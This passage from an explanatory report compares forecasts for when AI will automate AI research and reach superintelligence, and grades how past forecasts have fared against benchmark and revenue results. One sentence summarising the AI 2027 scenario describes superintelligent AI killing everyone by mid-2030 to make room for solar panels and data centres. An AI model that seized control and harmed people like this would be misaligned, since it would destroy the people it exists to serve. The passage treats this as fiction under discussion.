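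However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers can use better training methods and more computing power to run fewer but smarter systems, instead of simply running more of them. It also notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, although their brains are about the same size. If a small improvement in a machine can make as much difference, companies will have a strong reason to look for it. A large population of human-level AI researchers might then be a short stage on the way to more capable systems, provided that these researchers can recognise work better than their own.

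## Forecast dates and how past forecasts have done

Forecast dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to the 2050s, but they don't all refer to the same event. AI could take over AI research years before it surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work, and robots might take even longer to replace people in mines and factories.

Three definitions help distinguish the forecast dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later steps. A company has a superhuman AI researcher if it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually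 all intellectual tasks. It doesn't require robots, and it could still fall short of superintelligence, which must far exceed the experts.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. The coder can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Copies of it speed up AI research, which leads to a superhuman AI researcher later in 2027 and superintelligence around the end of the year. The superintelligent systems then direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres.

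The story is based on separate forecasts of its steps. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long superintelligence would take to follow if training runs used no more computing power than before. The median estimate is about one year, with wide error margins.

2027 was the most likely year, which can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20 per cent, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each, and all later years together 45 per cent. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes one half. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives Kokotajlo's own median as 2028 and says the other authors' medians were later. It suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the authors as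 a group thought events would probably move more slowly.

### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with actual events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The scenario also put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, which the AI Futures Project considers basically right.

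The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, but there was no sign of this. OpenBrain protects itself against the best criminal hackers, whereas the authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against today's AI agents. Their biggest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get, though public attention hardly affects how fast AI improves.

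Commercial growth was faster than in the scenario. The largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The most important prediction to check is how much AI speeds up research, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. Second Thoughts, a newsletter critical of the scenario, points out that in the authors' own earlier grading, this speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. Their overall score of 65 per cent came mainly from measures such as benchmark results and data centre construction.

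But Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that by November AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research rose very quickly in 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

### Earlier, later and earlier again

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. AI progressed more slowly during 2025 than in the scenario, and they moved their forecasts later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, but three months later it was mid-2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that several of the authors moved towards FutureSearch's more conservative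 dates in 2025, and that two of them returned to earlier dates in early 2026.

The August update introduced a simple way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19:

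log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. If the remainder doubles every 3.5 months, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date is November 2027. If the current uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date is spring 2030. Disagreement about these inputs can therefore move the date by more than two years.

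METR's report then changed the forecasts again. All the forecasters in the November update think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much.

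Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. They forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated, and in mid-2028 by extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. They also ran their full model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, which gave a median of February 2027. The predictions were later when they also required that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

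The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company. METR's result was also unlikely under the full model. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The forecast of February 2027 therefore comes from runs that looked very unlikely in August. If METR's figure is too high, selecting those runs makes the forecast worse.

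### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra also starts from METR's report and writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", which would mean by November 2027.

An invented example shows how this could fit into a year. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The first year's worth of progress takes six months, the second takes three months and the third takes six weeks. Four years' worth takes just over 11 months, and the total never reaches 12 months, however many more follow. If the pace rises by only 20 per cent each time, four years' worth takes about 19 months. If the pace stays at twice the old one, it takes two years.

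The date depends on how strongly each gain speeds up the next, and measuring the current pace can't establish that. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves, but the extrapolation also rests on the assumptions behind the tenfold researcher uplift, which Cotra calls very uncertain. Cotra also uses the word "naively", which Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads as acknowledging that the extrapolation oversimplifies.

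Tadepalli (2026) gives the most direct reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will take over this research, but think it will then lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that point, so it shouldn't change their minds. This is a strong objection to any date for superintelligence that rests mainly on METR's findings, but it does not affect the dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

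Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers close to ten times as fast. Under one model of research, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep its latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of their team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times over GPT-5.2. The total speed-up compared with having no AI is probably larger.

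Two other writers separate the questions similarly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

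### Mid-2028

Chan and colleagues write that tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest that AI will reach a more modest milestone, automating months-long AI research projects, by mid-2028.

A rough calculation with METR's time horizons gives a similar date. In April 2026, the best models could do tasks of about three hours with 80 per cent success. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, models would reach 500 hours in about June 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the slower rate METR originally found, they would reach it in August 2030.

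Even if the trend continues, a company might still need people after that date. A reader of Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objected that a junior programmer who can handle tasks that take several weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at planning a project that takes several years.

### Several decades

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave one of the longest timelines, putting human-level AI about three decades away. They argued that AI had gained only a few broad abilities, such as playing complex games and using language, while the computing power used for training grew enormously, and that it still lacked others, such as staying on course through long projects. They also argued that developers couldn't keep increasing their spending at the same rate for many more years because it would take up too much of the economy. If each remaining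 ability needs another huge increase in computing power, progress will take a long time.

Recent progress counts against part of this argument. AI agents have become much better at long projects, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't need enormous training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu's other argument, that AI researchers need new chips, laboratories and industries to achieve much, doesn't depend on how fast models improve.

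The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from that spring that also produced distant dates. The institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

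The question covers every non-physical occupation, so a single exception would delay the date. It leaves out mainly physical jobs, so the answers are not dates for a robot economy. Respondents had to assume that the event would happen this century. If someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it won't, an answer of 2050 means only a 40 per cent chance that it happens by then (0.5 × 0.8).

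This poll and some forecasts that seem to contradict it could both be right. For example, AI could automate research projects in 2028 and still not outperform lawyers and managers until 2050. But the poll's milestone is very similar to top-expert-dominating AI, which Lifland and colleagues think has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, so different definitions can't explain most of the gap of more than twenty years between the two forecasts. Part of the gap may exist because the institute polled people before METR's report and the mathematical results of late 2026.

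### The dates side by side

Robotics has the fewest dated forecasts. The table includes Denain and Rivière's estimate of humanoid production, though making several million humanoids a year would fall far short of automating the economy. It also includes Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Method | Main assumption |
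|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 | Scenario based on a forecast of each step | A superhuman coder in March 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Trends, and a model matched to METR's findings | METR's findings are right and nobody slows AI down |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same, with the authors' judgement | Skill at AI research soon carries over to other fields |
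| Cotra | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | Naive extrapolation from METR's report | The acceleration compounds |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 | Trend in the company's automation figures | The last tasks are no harder to automate |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation | Recent trends continue |
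| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Judgement | AI gains the learning abilities it lacks |
| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million humanoid robots a year | End of 2030, plausibly | Earlier surges in production | Demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | Poll median | It happens this century |
| Experts | The same | 2050 | Poll median | It happens this century |
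| Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) | Human-level AI | About 2055 | Past gains from computing power | Missing abilities need far more computing power |

### What forecasters got wrong

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

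| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
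| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did, but Todd's forecasts were still far too low. One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

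Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecasts were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. They expected 62 per cent on the cybersecurity test Cybench, but the result was 82. Forecasts depend a great deal on who makes them, as Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025.

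Company leaders have a good forecasting record, but their boldest prediction is still unresolved. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, could arrive by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6 per cent in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Forecasters also tend to be too confident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges differed so much that no answer could fall within more than half of them. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) found the same overconfidence on every question. The gap between the poll's date of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 suggests that many people's ranges for advanced AI are also too narrow.

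### From benchmarks to superintelligence

People who forecast benchmarks and revenue well deserve more trust about next year's benchmarks and revenue. Their record is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast superintelligence, partly because forecasting errors on different questions aren't independent. Test scores, task lengths and sales all rose faster than expected, largely because AI progress stayed on its faster trend. Someone who guessed this correctly would have done well on most of the questions without understanding anything about an intelligence explosion.

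AI has become far more capable than Todd and most other forecasters expected, but they were right that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. It is therefore risky to infer the date of a robot economy, or of any other large change in the world, from test results.

A forecaster can also get the date wrong despite getting most of the inputs right. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a commenter quotes an assessment of Cotra's and Davidson's older forecasts, which found that they were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold.

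Current dates for superintelligence depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which is at least as uncertain as the dates themselves, and on how quickly skill at AI research carries over to everything else. No forecaster has a record on either question yet, because no AI system has taken over AI research.
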